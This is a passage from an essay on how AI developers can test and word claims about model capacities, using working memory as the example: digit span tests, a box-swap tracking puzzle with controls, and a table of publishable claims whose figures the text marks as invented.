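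These replies are effective against dismissals that rest only on a label, but they don't show that any model has a given capacity, and Hussain and colleagues don't claim that they do. Using the same standards also doesn't require using the same test. For example, researchers gave gibbons a fair test of tool use only when they raised the tools off the ground.

### An example: does the model have good working memory?

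Suppose a developer wants to announce that its new model has good working memory. In people, working memory means holding information in mind while doing something with it. One common test is the backward digit span, in which a person hears 4 9 2 7 and answers 7 2 9 4. De Langis and colleagues cite average human spans of seven digits forwards and five backwards. The six open models they tested could repeat 50 digits, but the longest list most of them could reverse was between 11 and 20 digits.

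Reversing 20 digits does not show that a model has four times the working memory of a person who can reverse five, because the model still has the digits in its prompt. A person with the list on paper could also reverse far more than five.

To publish a ranking, the developer could keep the digit test, give it to several models in many wordings and check that the ranking stays the same. To publish a forecast, it would need to try the model on a sample of the intended work, such as applying a customer's changes to an order, or use scales like those of Zhou and colleagues. Those scales don't include one for working memory, which the researchers call "not very insightful for AI systems", so the forecast could not use the term. The digit test can also show where models resemble people. Both recall fewer digits in reverse order than in the original order, although reversing cut the human span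 by about 30% and most models' spans by more than half.

Adapting the test would mean finding a task where the answer isn't already in the prompt. For example, a ball is in box 2, and someone swaps the contents of boxes 2 and 5, then 5 and 3, then 1 and 2. The ball is now in box 3, but this isn't stated in the prompt. A model that names the starting box or the last box mentioned would answer 2. A control prompt has just as many swaps, but none of them moves the ball. If the model does well on the control and gets steadily worse as the ball moves more often, its difficulty is probably with updating the location, not with reading a long prompt.

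The developer should run these puzzles both with and without written reasoning, because a model that writes down each new location can look it up later.

The developer of an AI-specific test of working memory would first have to show that models have anything like it. Similar work on people took decades. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that working memory was more than short-term storage, and by 1999 the evidence increasingly suggested that the two were connected but distinct. The developer could give many unrelated models some tasks that require only finding information in the prompt and others that require changing it. If one factor explained all the results, there would be no reason to assume a separate working memory. If the results required two factors, the developer would still have to check that the second didn't just reflect model size and that it predicted mistakes on other tasks.

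Each study would support a different sentence. The figures for the developer's model are invented:

| Study | What the developer could publish |
|---|---|
| Digit test, several models and wordings | "Our model reversed longer lists than model B in all 30 wordings." |
| Trial on a sample of the intended work | "We expect it to apply about 80% of order changes like these correctly." |
| Digit test, compared with people | "Like people, it finds reversing a list harder than repeating it." |
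| Adapted test with boxes | "Without writing out steps, it tracked a ball through six moves in 90% of new puzzles, and the two shortcuts we tested do not explain this." |
| AI-specific test | "It scores above 80% of the models we sampled on updating information, a measure that predicts errors in long tasks." |

None of these sentences mentions working memory. Lin suggests bringing the term back by developing "computational analogs" of human constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory but allow for a different mechanism. A model's analog of working memory might be the ability to keep track of changing information that the prompt doesn't state outright. The developer could then describe the box result as evidence of working memory in this limited sense, as long as the definition appears beside the claim. To compare how much working memory the model and a person have, the developer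 would first need evidence that the puzzles measure the same thing in both.

For most developers, the box study is probably the most useful for the effort involved. It needs one model, a program that generates puzzles and a few people to check that the puzzles are solvable, and it shows something about how the model gets its answers. The AI-specific test needs dozens of unrelated models, and the developer might have to recalibrate it for the next generation of models.
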